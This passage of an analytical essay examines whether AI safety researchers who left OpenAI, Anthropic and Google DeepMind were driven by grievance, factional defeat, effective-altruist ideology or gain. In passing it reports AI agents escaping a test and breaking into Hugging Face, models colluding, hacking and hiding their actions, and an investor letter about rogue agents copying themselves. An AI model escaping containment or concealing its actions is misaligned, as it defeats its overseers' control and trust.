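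We would also expect people who were settling scores to name those they blamed. Leike thanked his colleagues and did not mention Altman in his resignation statement, and Sharma hardly mentioned Anthropic. Saunders answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. Markov's declaration looks much more like the product of a grievance, but documents and other witnesses could confirm or refute his central accusation, which concerned what Altman knew about the exit agreements.

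Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the strongest evidence against the charge. He believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth for the freedom to make criticisms he had not yet worked out. The financial loss alone does not rule out revenge, since angry people sometimes give up money to hurt an employer. But giving it up for criticisms he had yet to work out makes more sense as a precaution by someone who expected to learn or decide something important later.

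The critics' case is strongest where outsiders could not check the leavers' claims. A dismissed employee has a reason to recast misconduct as principled dissent, and only Aschenbrenner's word supports his account of what OpenAI's lawyer and personnel staff told him. The Right to Warn signatories blamed confidentiality agreements for their lack of detail. Kokotajlo's case shows that such obligations were real, but someone with nothing to reveal could give the same excuse. Platformer, which sympathised with the signatories, warned that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

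Campbell testified two years later about what appears to be the same episode. According to NeuronFeed, she said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Her testimony makes Kokotajlo's complaint more credible, though she had signed the 2025 brief with him and is not a fully independent witness. Knowing the dates of the board's review and the Indian release would settle the matter better than knowing why either of them left.

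## Were the leavers simply the side that lost?

Some observers saw the OpenAI departures only as the end of a power struggle, not as a sign of misconduct or bitterness. On this account, one group wanted to release products quickly, another wanted to be more careful, and the careful group lost and left. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* suggested in May 2024 that the resignations of Sutskever and Leike might point to a wider divide, but were "at least as likely" to be "the last gasp of dissent over the firm's strategy of speed". If so, outsiders can learn from the resignations who runs OpenAI, but very little about whether its AI is safe.

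### The board crisis and the staff letter

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Fortune, 2023) but gave no example. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public (Fortune, 2023). These reports encouraged the idea that the company had split into two camps.

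Most of the staff backed Altman. In a letter that DailyAI reprinted, they called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. They also complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* reported that 738 of 770 employees had signed, while The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number at 747. On 21 November the company agreed to rehire Altman, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

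The staff letter is also the main evidence that links later leavers to the losing side. Gizmodo checked a copy with 702 names and did not find Leike, Aschenbrenner, Saunders or Kokotajlo, all of whom had left OpenAI by the time it published the article. It warned that they might have signed later. That is a serious possibility, because the copy was missing the names of 68 of the 770 employees, and the two reported totals imply that between 36 and 45 of those 68 later signed. During the crisis, Leike had posted on X that he thought the board should resign, which was the letter's central demand.

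A signature is no better a sign of someone's camp. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then said he regretted it and signed. According to a report on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she had signed only because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, thought employees had supported him out of fear of retaliation, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner was attributing a motive to her opponents, and Campbell's account shows that it did not fit all of them.

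### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why the previous board had dismissed Altman. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

According to OpenAI's summary, the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or about the pace of development. WilmerHale attributed it to a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman. The firm found that the board had described its reasons accurately in public and had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters the review had concluded that the old board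 "acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in the written summary.

These findings count against the view that the later departures were the defeat of a safety camp. If the directors did not dismiss Altman over safety or speed, his return was not a victory for speed over safety. A critic who argues that the crisis had nothing to do with safety cannot also argue that safety staff attempted a coup and lost. The finding that the directors acted in good faith also counts against the suspicion that they used safety as a pretext for taking power.

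However, the board's job was to oversee both the chief executive and safety, so distrust of him and worry about safety are hard to separate. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two years later, her fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had doubted whether it had meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice reported. Directors could be alarmed by this without believing that any particular product was dangerous. WilmerHale examined why the board acted, so its conclusion does not settle whether OpenAI was being careful enough.

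### Toner's criticism and the new board's reply

In her first long interview about the crisis, on a TED podcast in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said, for example, that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, wrote that her comments, taken alone, "could be downplayed as sour grapes from the ringleader of a failed coup". He took them more seriously because Leike had just made similarly damaging accusations.

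According to TechYes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, Taylor's statement to the podcast began, "We are disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", and went on to cite the WilmerHale review. The opening is the closest his reply comes to commenting on her motives. It implies that she could not let the matter go, but does not accuse her of dishonesty or revenge. Transformer objected that the statement failed to address her specific claims.

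Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, gave a more specific reply in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable answer to Toner's example, since managers who expected a minor release might not have thought to tell the board. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and regretted that Toner was revisiting the issues "rather than moving forward". The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they agreed with Toner and McCauley that effective regulation was needed.

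Outsiders were less restrained. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CIO Dive that "adults are now running the company", in place of academics and technologists who "may have been driven by esoteric agendas". Others blamed effective altruism by name. In Metacast's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, the podcast's host said the coverage had led him to imagine Toner as a technology pessimist or "a kind of maniacal power seeker using safety policy as her cudgel". He changed his mind after meeting her.

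The trial in 2026 produced better evidence about Altman's honesty than any guess about Toner's motives. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", as RTÉ reported, but he had lost the same fight as Toner. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had not lost that fight, and had moved to rehire Altman while she was interim chief executive in November 2023. Yet she testified that he had at times deceived her and would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* recorded. Murati had left the company by then and may have had other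 reasons to criticise him, but they cannot include resentment over a failed attempt to remove him.

### Leike's statement and the missing computing power

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for his research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. But he said his disagreement with the leadership over its "core priorities" had reached a "breaking point", and his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he ended by telling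 OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change its culture.

Most of this is opinion, but OpenAI could measure whether the team was short of computing power, as he complained. The company had promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. They said the company's quarterly computing budgets gave the team far less than 20 percent, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

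One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether the promised 20 percent of computing power meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. If it had planned to provide most of the computing power at the end, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. The repeated refusals and the early end of the team make that reading less plausible, though OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 members within the company and could have continued the work there.

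Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity, and some may have belonged to the side that lost. Five said that the team's chip shortage grew worse after the board crisis, which fits the idea that the winners were punishing the losing side. Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI after Altman's return, and the sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. The remaining source said that the shortage had existed from the start, which would make punishment a less likely explanation. In both accounts, the team did not get the share of chips it had expected.

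### How many safety staff left?

In August 2024, four months after he resigned, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures were not "a coordinated thing" but people "sort of individually giving up". Those who left included John Schulman, one of the company's founders, and several researchers who had said little in public.

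OpenAI gave Goldman much the same answer as it had given to the Right to Warn letter, and did not dispute the number. But the number is one former employee's estimate, and it is harder to interpret without knowing how quickly other OpenAI staff were leaving. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not speak to everyone's reasons, and that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. So the loss of 14 people from this group does not mean that all 14 shared Leike's or Kokotajlo's fears.

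Kokotajlo's account gives some support to the view that the leavers were the side that lost. He said that safety staff were "being increasingly marginalized" and that the removal of three safety-minded directors in November 2023 "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He also thought that incentives led those who stayed to conclude that it would be good for humanity if their company won the race to AGI.

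### Does losing explain the warnings?

The winning side in the board crisis prevailed because almost the entire staff threatened to leave, not because it showed that OpenAI was safe. Fortune (2023) observed that the result also suited the company's shareholders. Neither fact helps anyone judge whether OpenAI could control a system smarter than its makers. Losing does not make the other side right either, so knowing only that Leike lost is no reason to trust his warning more or less.

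Kokotajlo's and Leike's accounts suggest that the crisis explains when they left better than why they were worried. Kokotajlo said that his concerns began before the crisis and that he had already been thinking of leaving. Leike described a long disagreement and a decline in safety culture "over the past years". Both were looking back, however, and may have misremembered when they started to worry. Losing also did not lead everyone to issue a warning. Sutskever lost more visibly than anyone, and Fortune (2024) took his farewell statement to suggest that safety was not why he was leaving.

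The critics' better argument is that people who lose a dispute over priorities tend to describe the other side as reckless. Leike disagreed with Altman and Brockman about what he called "core priorities". In their reply, according to Kahn, Altman and Brockman put much more weight on rigorous testing of current models than on theoretical work about future ones. A sincere and careful person could hold that view. The head of almost any research team would also like more chips, so Leike's general verdict that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" is roughly what we would expect from someone in his position, even at a fairly careful company.

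But OpenAI chose the 20 percent figure itself, while telling the public how seriously it took the danger. If Kahn's sources are right, Leike was asking for something much closer to what his superiors had promised, not just for more than they thought sensible. That would be good evidence that OpenAI gave the work a lower priority than it had announced. It would be weaker evidence of recklessness, because managers might have decided that the chips would do more for safety elsewhere. Outsiders would need to see how OpenAI used the chips to know.

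Writers can also describe the same kind of exit more kindly. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They too had disagreed with the leadership, but Gizmodo attributed their departure to a division over safety and did not call them a defeated faction. They left without a public vote or a failed attempt to remove Altman, so nobody could point to a specific day when they lost.

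## Were warnings put down to effective altruism or "doomer" ideology?

Critics were already blaming ideology for warnings about AI before most of these researchers left their companies. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, a16z, that was not about resignations. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

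Andreessen borrowed economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "bootleggers" in reform movements. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers made money from the illegal trade it created. Andreessen applied the terms to people who want to restrict AI, calling them Baptists if they are sincere but naive and bootleggers if they expect to profit from the restrictions. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The categories are therefore hard to apply to a safety researcher, who can be sincere and also draw a salary.

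He accepted that it was not enough to "impugn their motives", and he also argued that the warnings were wrong. He said that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He also asked what evidence could prove the believers mistaken. He then offered three explanations for their alarm: developers who warn about their own work are boasting about its importance, safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and concern about AI risk has turned into a cult. He denied that the believers had any "secret knowledge" to justify their extreme views.

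These explanations fit some leavers better than others. Andreessen suspected developers of boasting because they kept building what they said was dangerous, and he told readers to "watch their actions, not their words". A developer who resigns has matched actions to words, so by that test Coxon is more credible than an executive who signs a warning and goes back to work. The charge of being paid fits better when someone leaves one safety job for another. Josh Engels went from Google DeepMind to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Free Press Journal reported. But he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would probably have paid him more.

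Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, applied Andreessen's argument to Andreessen himself, pointing out that his optimism would also raise the value of AI companies. That is a fair description of his interests, but it does not answer his question about evidence.

### From the OpenAI board to the leavers

Five months later, investors and journalists used ideology to explain why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication had endangered benefits such as free doctors and nearly free tutors. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* noted that the crisis had left Khosla and other investors with shares of uncertain value.

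Semafor also counted three people with deep EA ties on the six-member board, and joked that the movement's followers were more effective "on message boards than in boardrooms". *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, in the newsletter Obsolete, quoted both remarks to dispute Semafor's article. The three were not a majority, so they also needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale's findings, as OpenAI summarised them, also count against blaming ideology.

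By December 2023, Silicon Valley was split between "doomers" and "effective accelerationists", who wanted to develop AI faster (Robison, 2023). Anyone who left OpenAI over safety after that was likely to be labeled a doomer, whatever they said.

In August 2024, Goldman reported this explanation alongside Kokotajlo's count of the safety staff who had left. She summarised the views of critics including the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. They thought that AGI was decades away, and that money from organisations with EA ties encouraged a fixation on extinction, which would lead to laws that stifled innovation. Their example was SB 1047, a California bill, supported by groups with EA ties, to regulate the most powerful models.

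The complaint was about how donors had shaped a field and a bill. Goldman did not report that any of the three had accused Kokotajlo or his colleagues of repeating what donors wanted to hear. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, had themselves questioned the company's motives, writing to the bill's sponsor that its complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Critics did not make ideology the main explanation for a particular person's resignation until 2026, when Goertzel and Thayer did so with Coxon's.

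### The critique from the left

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attack effective altruism from the left. In a 2024 paper they grouped it with six other belief systems under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these ideas drive the attempt to build AGI and traced them to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In September 2026 Jeff Jarvis, who writes about journalism and technology, sent the critique to reporters.

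Like Andreessen, Gebru and Torres criticize people who fear AI, but they agree with him on little else. He calls developing AI a moral obligation, while they think nobody should try to build AGI, because engineers cannot properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose. They see the people who want to speed up AI and the people who fear it as two branches of one movement. Gebru is best known for studying harms such as biased or hateful AI output. Andreessen treats worry about these harms as another form of doomerism and calls its proponents "thought police".

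Their critique is therefore a poor defense of a company against someone who has left it. It gives readers a reason to be wary of a leaver's prediction of extinction, if the leaver took that prediction from the movement. But Gebru and Torres accuse the companies' leaders of much the same beliefs, and they agree with the leavers that the companies are building something unsafe. A reporter who used their paper to dismiss Coxon and trust Anthropic would be ignoring both points. The history in the paper also has limited force, because a belief that grew out of disreputable ideas can still be true.

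### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics who blame ideology often treat three claims as one. The claims are that the departing researchers hold the ideology, that they held it before they joined and so learned nothing alarming on the job, and that a funded network directs what they say. A critic could prove the first claim without any evidence for the third.

The best evidence of what someone believes is their own account. Coxon called himself a doomer, on one definition of the word, so the label fits him in that sense. Links to EA institutions are less reliable evidence. Irpan (2024), a researcher explaining his move into AI safety, wrote that people often say they are attacking the research field when they are attacking the community around it. He read LessWrong posts when someone sent them to him but had no account there, and he found the community worth meeting "in moderation".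 A critic who classed every safety researcher as an effective altruist would be wrong about people like him.

Appearing on an EA website doesn't show what someone is worried about either. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay on the movement's main forum, describes a campaign the writer began inside the company after learning that Google sold cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. The campaign grew into an attempt to stop Google from signing a military AI deal. These complaints are about present uses of AI, and many people who have never heard of effective altruism share them.

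A critic can show that a leaver learned nothing from the job only by comparing the later warning with dated statements from before the person was hired. In Coxon's case, Goertzel's and DePue's accounts support different conclusions. Kokotajlo's case is clearer, because he told Goldman what he had expected when he joined OpenAI in 2022. The plan, as he understood it, was for the industry to study the long-term risks of AGI and promise to act if its systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Governments could then use those promises as a template for laws. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

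Kokotajlo already believed that AGI could be dangerous when he joined OpenAI, but he did not expect the company to abandon the plan, or he would have had little reason to join. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. These claims concern the company's internal conduct, which nobody could have learned about from an EA forum. His beliefs may have made him quicker to see censorship in ordinary editing, but his account could be checked against internal messages and what colleagues said.

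Other researchers who left relied on new evidence that was not secret. Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, cited an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engels cited reports of models colluding, hacking and hiding what they had done, though he did not think the separate incidents especially dangerous. Andreessen was partly right, since neither man needed secret knowledge. But both were responding to events that anyone can investigate, which partly answers his complaint that believers point to nothing testable.

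The claim that a network directs researchers who leave would need evidence such as a draft that someone else wrote, an instruction about timing, or money that depended on what the researcher said.

### The Stanford Review's chain of ties

In October 2026, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed attempt to show such a network. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. It said they exploited the Hugging Face incident, a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and Coxon's resignation.

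The petition's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development, in the wording that SmarterX, a commercial blog, reproduced. That is less than a call for the government to slow AI down, which is how the newspaper described the petition. Fortune (2026) explained that the tools were for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", so a person could sign while hoping that nobody would use them.

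The table follows the newspaper's chain of ties from the petition to Coxon.

| Link | What The Stanford Review reports | How much it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The petition's backers | Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support | Shows that activists helped to organise a petition, which is usual |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight | EA Forum account since 2015; speaker at an EA conference in 2016; director at the EA-linked funder Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | If accurate, good evidence of long involvement in EA |
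| Longview's money | $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried | FTX collapsed in 2022, before the dates given for Hedley's job |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight | Worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, it calls an effective altruist | Cites nothing for the label, and a founder's beliefs are not an employee's |
| Adler's donation | Gave to a political committee that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic | Suggests shared political aims; the money came from Adler and did not go to him |
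| Encode's funders | The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both founded and led by Jaan Tallinn | Overstated, at least for the institute |
| METR and Redwood Research | Founders and staff with EA jobs, grants and forum accounts investigated the Hugging Face incident | Bears on the investigators' outlook; OpenAI itself had disclosed the incident |
| Coxon | Encode's general counsel and Kokotajlo reposted his announcement within minutes | Bears on publicity, not on how he reached his views |

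Two of the descriptions look doubtful. Crawford is best known for promoting the study of technological and industrial progress. Some effective altruists share that interest, but it does not make him one. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a major donor to work on AI risk, so the newspaper is right to connect him with both of Encode's funders. But he was one of several founders of the Future of Life Institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its most prominent leader. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, described the Survival and Flourishing Fund only as "partly funded" by Tallinn. Nobody disputes that Encode's donors worry about AI, and correcting these details would not change that.

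More importantly, the newspaper does not mention that Adler and Hedley had both worked at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Adler had quit the company and warned that AI labs were taking a "risky gamble". Helping AI company employees petition the government is an obvious thing for someone with that history to do. Readers who learn only about his later employer and his donation will think his actions need a more elaborate explanation. Hedley has a stronger EA history, but he too may simply have been worried about OpenAI as a former employee.

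The newspaper also has to account for the signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. A network that controlled Guidelight and Encode would still not control several hundred people at competing firms, though a critic could reasonably point out that almost half the signatories came from one company. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so those people were not looking for attention.

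The other ties include a marriage, a shared house and a former romance. They show that many people who work on AI risk know each other, which is a good reason not to count their opinions as independent. None is evidence that anyone told departing employees what to say. The newspaper conceded that the proposals "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", then suggested that safety might be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", without saying what those were.

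### Why safety staff share these beliefs

People who worry about AI tend to apply for jobs making it safer, and companies have good reasons to hire them. We should therefore expect many people with ties to effective altruism on safety teams at both careful and careless companies. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of safety researchers at both kinds of company had such ties, knowing that a particular leaver had them would not help us judge which kind of company that person had left.

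This reply offers an innocent explanation for the ties, though the warnings could still be biased. It also leaves critics with the harder question of why some members of a team resign while others stay, if they all share an ideology. Ough reported that after Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who was still leading alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Their shared belief cannot by itself explain why only Coxon resigned. The two men might have differed in what they had seen, how much good they thought they could do from inside, or their personal circumstances.

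Resignations also change who remains at a company. While at Google DeepMind, O'Callahan wrote that one might expect the people most openly negative about AI to have left already, and that he had heard this was true to some extent. If so, a survey of current staff would understate how many people who have worked there were worried.

### O'Callahan's resignation as a test

Robert O'Callahan is a useful test case because, as far as published accounts show, his career did not run through EA institutions or safety teams. Financial Express reports that he earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, worked at IBM Research, and then led the development of the debugging tool rr at Mozilla. He co-founded a debugging company, Pernosco, and joined Google Research in 2022. The newspaper mentions no EA grant, job or membership, which leaves critics with little evidence of EA ties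 but does not prove that he had none.

He had encountered the movement's ideas. In November 2025 he left a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a reading area at DeepMind. He also signed the petition that Encode and Guidelight had supported. Someone determined to place him in the network could cite the book, the signature and his acquaintance with other signatories, which shows how little evidence such a connection requires.

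O'Callahan's reasons for resigning were partly religious. The usual excuse for building dangerous AI is that someone else will do it anyway. He thought this excuse was weaker for a Christian, because God would judge him for his own part. He wrote that he considered resigning almost every day, but stayed because his work was "quite far removed" from making AI more capable. When he did resign, he told colleagues that moving to a Google project that did not speed up AI was practically impossible.

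His faith explains why he felt responsible better than it explains why he thought AI was dangerous. During a three-week trip to DeepMind's offices in 2025, he asked colleagues what they expected, partly to see whether he should change his mind. Most believed they were moving quickly towards AGI, and he did not think he had met anyone who was strongly confident of avoiding disaster. The most relaxed were those who expected AGI to take a long time. This was an informal survey by a man with firm opinions who raised the subject himself, but he could not have collected this information from outside the company.

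O'Callahan (2026) also answered people who question motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He wrote that he had signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. He also suspected that the critics' objections were "partly rooted in fear", but he had no more evidence for that motive than many of the critics had for the motives they alleged. He was more careful in September, when he said he had seen no conclusive evidence of people exaggerating the risk to raise share prices or shut out competitors, according to 凤凰网.

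His case suggests that someone can come to share Coxon's or Kokotajlo's alarm without a career in effective altruism, though it does not show that the alarm is justified.

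## Did leavers or their companies stand to gain from the warnings?

Critics who say someone stood to gain make two separate charges. The first is that the leaver was preparing a new career or a rival company. The second is that warnings about AI benefit the companies that build it, by advertising how powerful their products are or by bringing in regulation that burdens competitors. A leaver could be guilty of the first while only harming the former employer, so evidence for one charge is rarely evidence for the other.

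### What the leavers did next

Most of the leavers kept working on AI. By October 2024, Ilya Sutskever had founded his own company, and Jan Leike and John Schulman had joined Anthropic, OpenAI's "archrival" (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The table shows what the main figures did and when they criticised their former company.

| Leaver | Next step | Criticised the former employer publicly? | Before the venture or new job? | Career or gain alleged? |
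|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | Founded Anthropic, 2021 | Little at the time | No | Later, against Anthropic as a company |
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic, May 2024 | Yes, 17 May 2024 | Yes, by 11 days | — |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founded Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Not on leaving; testified against Altman in 2026 | No | — |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Launched an investment fund, late 2024 | Yes, June 2024 | He announced both together | Hinted at in a 2025 headline |
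| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, 2024 | Yes, June 2024 | Apparently | — |
| Miles Brundage | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, announced January 2026 | Mildly, October 2024 | Yes | Meyer suggested that a shrinking job had frustrated him |
| Steven Adler and Page Hedley | Guidelight AI Standards, by July 2026 | Yes, both in 2025 | Apparently, for Adler | The Stanford Review questioned their network's "ultimate motives" |
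| Mrinank Sharma | Left the industry; hoped to study poetry | Vaguely, February 2026 | No venture | — |
| Jacob Coxon | Left the industry | Yes, September 2026 | No venture | Townhall asked what he stood to gain |

A dash again does not show that nobody made the allegation.

A later job in AI safety is weak evidence of a career motive, because people who sincerely think AI is dangerous will probably look for such work, as will people who hope to profit from seeming concerned. The order of events is more useful evidence, since nobody can promote a venture they haven't thought of. But public dates show only when people announced their plans, which they may have made months earlier.

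The people who founded OpenAI's clearest rivals said little against it when they left. Amodei had disagreed with OpenAI about its direction and its approach to safety, according to Mint. Concern about safety probably helped Anthropic's founders raise money. Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI risk, led a $124 million investment in the company in May 2021, as amuseonx points out. But the founders gave no prominent public warning about OpenAI at the time, so there was no such warning to attribute to a commercial motive. Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders when he left. He had more to gain when he testified against Altman two years later, because he had founded a competitor by then. Mira Murati, who gave similar testimony about Altman, had also founded one.

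Leike fits the charge better. He accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and announced 11 days later that he was joining Anthropic, a competitor known for its concern with safety. He may well have been talking to Anthropic when he wrote, which would have given him a reason to make OpenAI look bad. However, he could have changed jobs without posting anything, and Schulman made the same move while saying little in public. People also told Kahn that Leike's team had never received its promised computing power, which gives readers some reason to believe Leike whatever his motives were.

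Kokotajlo now works for the AI Futures Project, which relies on donors who worry about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $505,000 for the project in 2024 and more than $2 million in 2025, according to amuseonx. Someone in his position would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. But those grants do not explain why he earlier risked so much money to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

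Based on what is known so far, the charge that leavers stood to gain from their warnings does not fit Sharma or Coxon. Either man could still write a book or take a job in advocacy, but a critic could say that about anyone who resigns.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner built by far the largest business on his ideas about AI. Soon after OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he argued that AI would need enormous quantities of chips, electricity and data centres. Late that year he started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million, according to the German investors' article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). His backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (Singh, 2026) reported that the fund reached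 $45 billion in assets before heavy losses on borrowed money in July 2026 cut it to around $10 billion.

He discussed the planned fund with Dwarkesh Patel in the same June 2024 interview in which he accused OpenAI of weak security. Goldman's 2025 profile of him carried a headline about turning a "viral AI prophecy into profit". The headline describes what happened without claiming that he spoke out to make money. The attention probably did help him find investors, but the prospect of publicity cannot explain his earlier memo to OpenAI's directors, which hardly anyone outside the company would have known about.

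His financial interest is a better reason to discount his forecasts of rapid progress than his complaints about security. People who expect AI to advance quickly have a reason to invest in his fund. His claim that OpenAI could not protect its secrets from foreign spies does little to raise the price of AI shares, and might lead governments to slow the companies down.

Aschenbrenner was still making such forecasts in November 2026, when he predicted in a letter to investors that "a civilization of alien geniuses" would arrive by 2028 unless regulators banned it, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*. The letter also described groups of rogue AI agents that steal bitcoin and rent servers to copy themselves. Anthropic was his fund's largest unlisted holding until it went public that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. Aschenbrenner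 would probably lose money if fear of rogue agents led to strict laws, which is a reason to take that part of the letter somewhat more seriously. That reason no longer holds if frightening stories also persuade investors that AI is powerful, because he could then gain from telling them.

Recent share prices give a little evidence that alarm can hurt investors in AI. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reported that comments by Amodei and Altman in September 2026 added to investors' fears of a slowdown in AI development. Every position Aschenbrenner's fund had disclosed for the end of that month then lost value, and shares in its largest stock holding, the data-centre company SharonAI, fell 58 percent in October. Investors had other worries that autumn, including company debt, so the warnings may have caused only a small part of the fall.

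### Brundage and the charge of hype

Brundage said he was leaving partly because he hoped to found or join a nonprofit that worked on AI policy. He wanted people to believe his warnings and expected them to question his motives if he stayed, because warnings about the urgency of AI's dangers "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

Independence was difficult to arrange even then. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He told readers he had not decided whether to accept, since the help "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his work.

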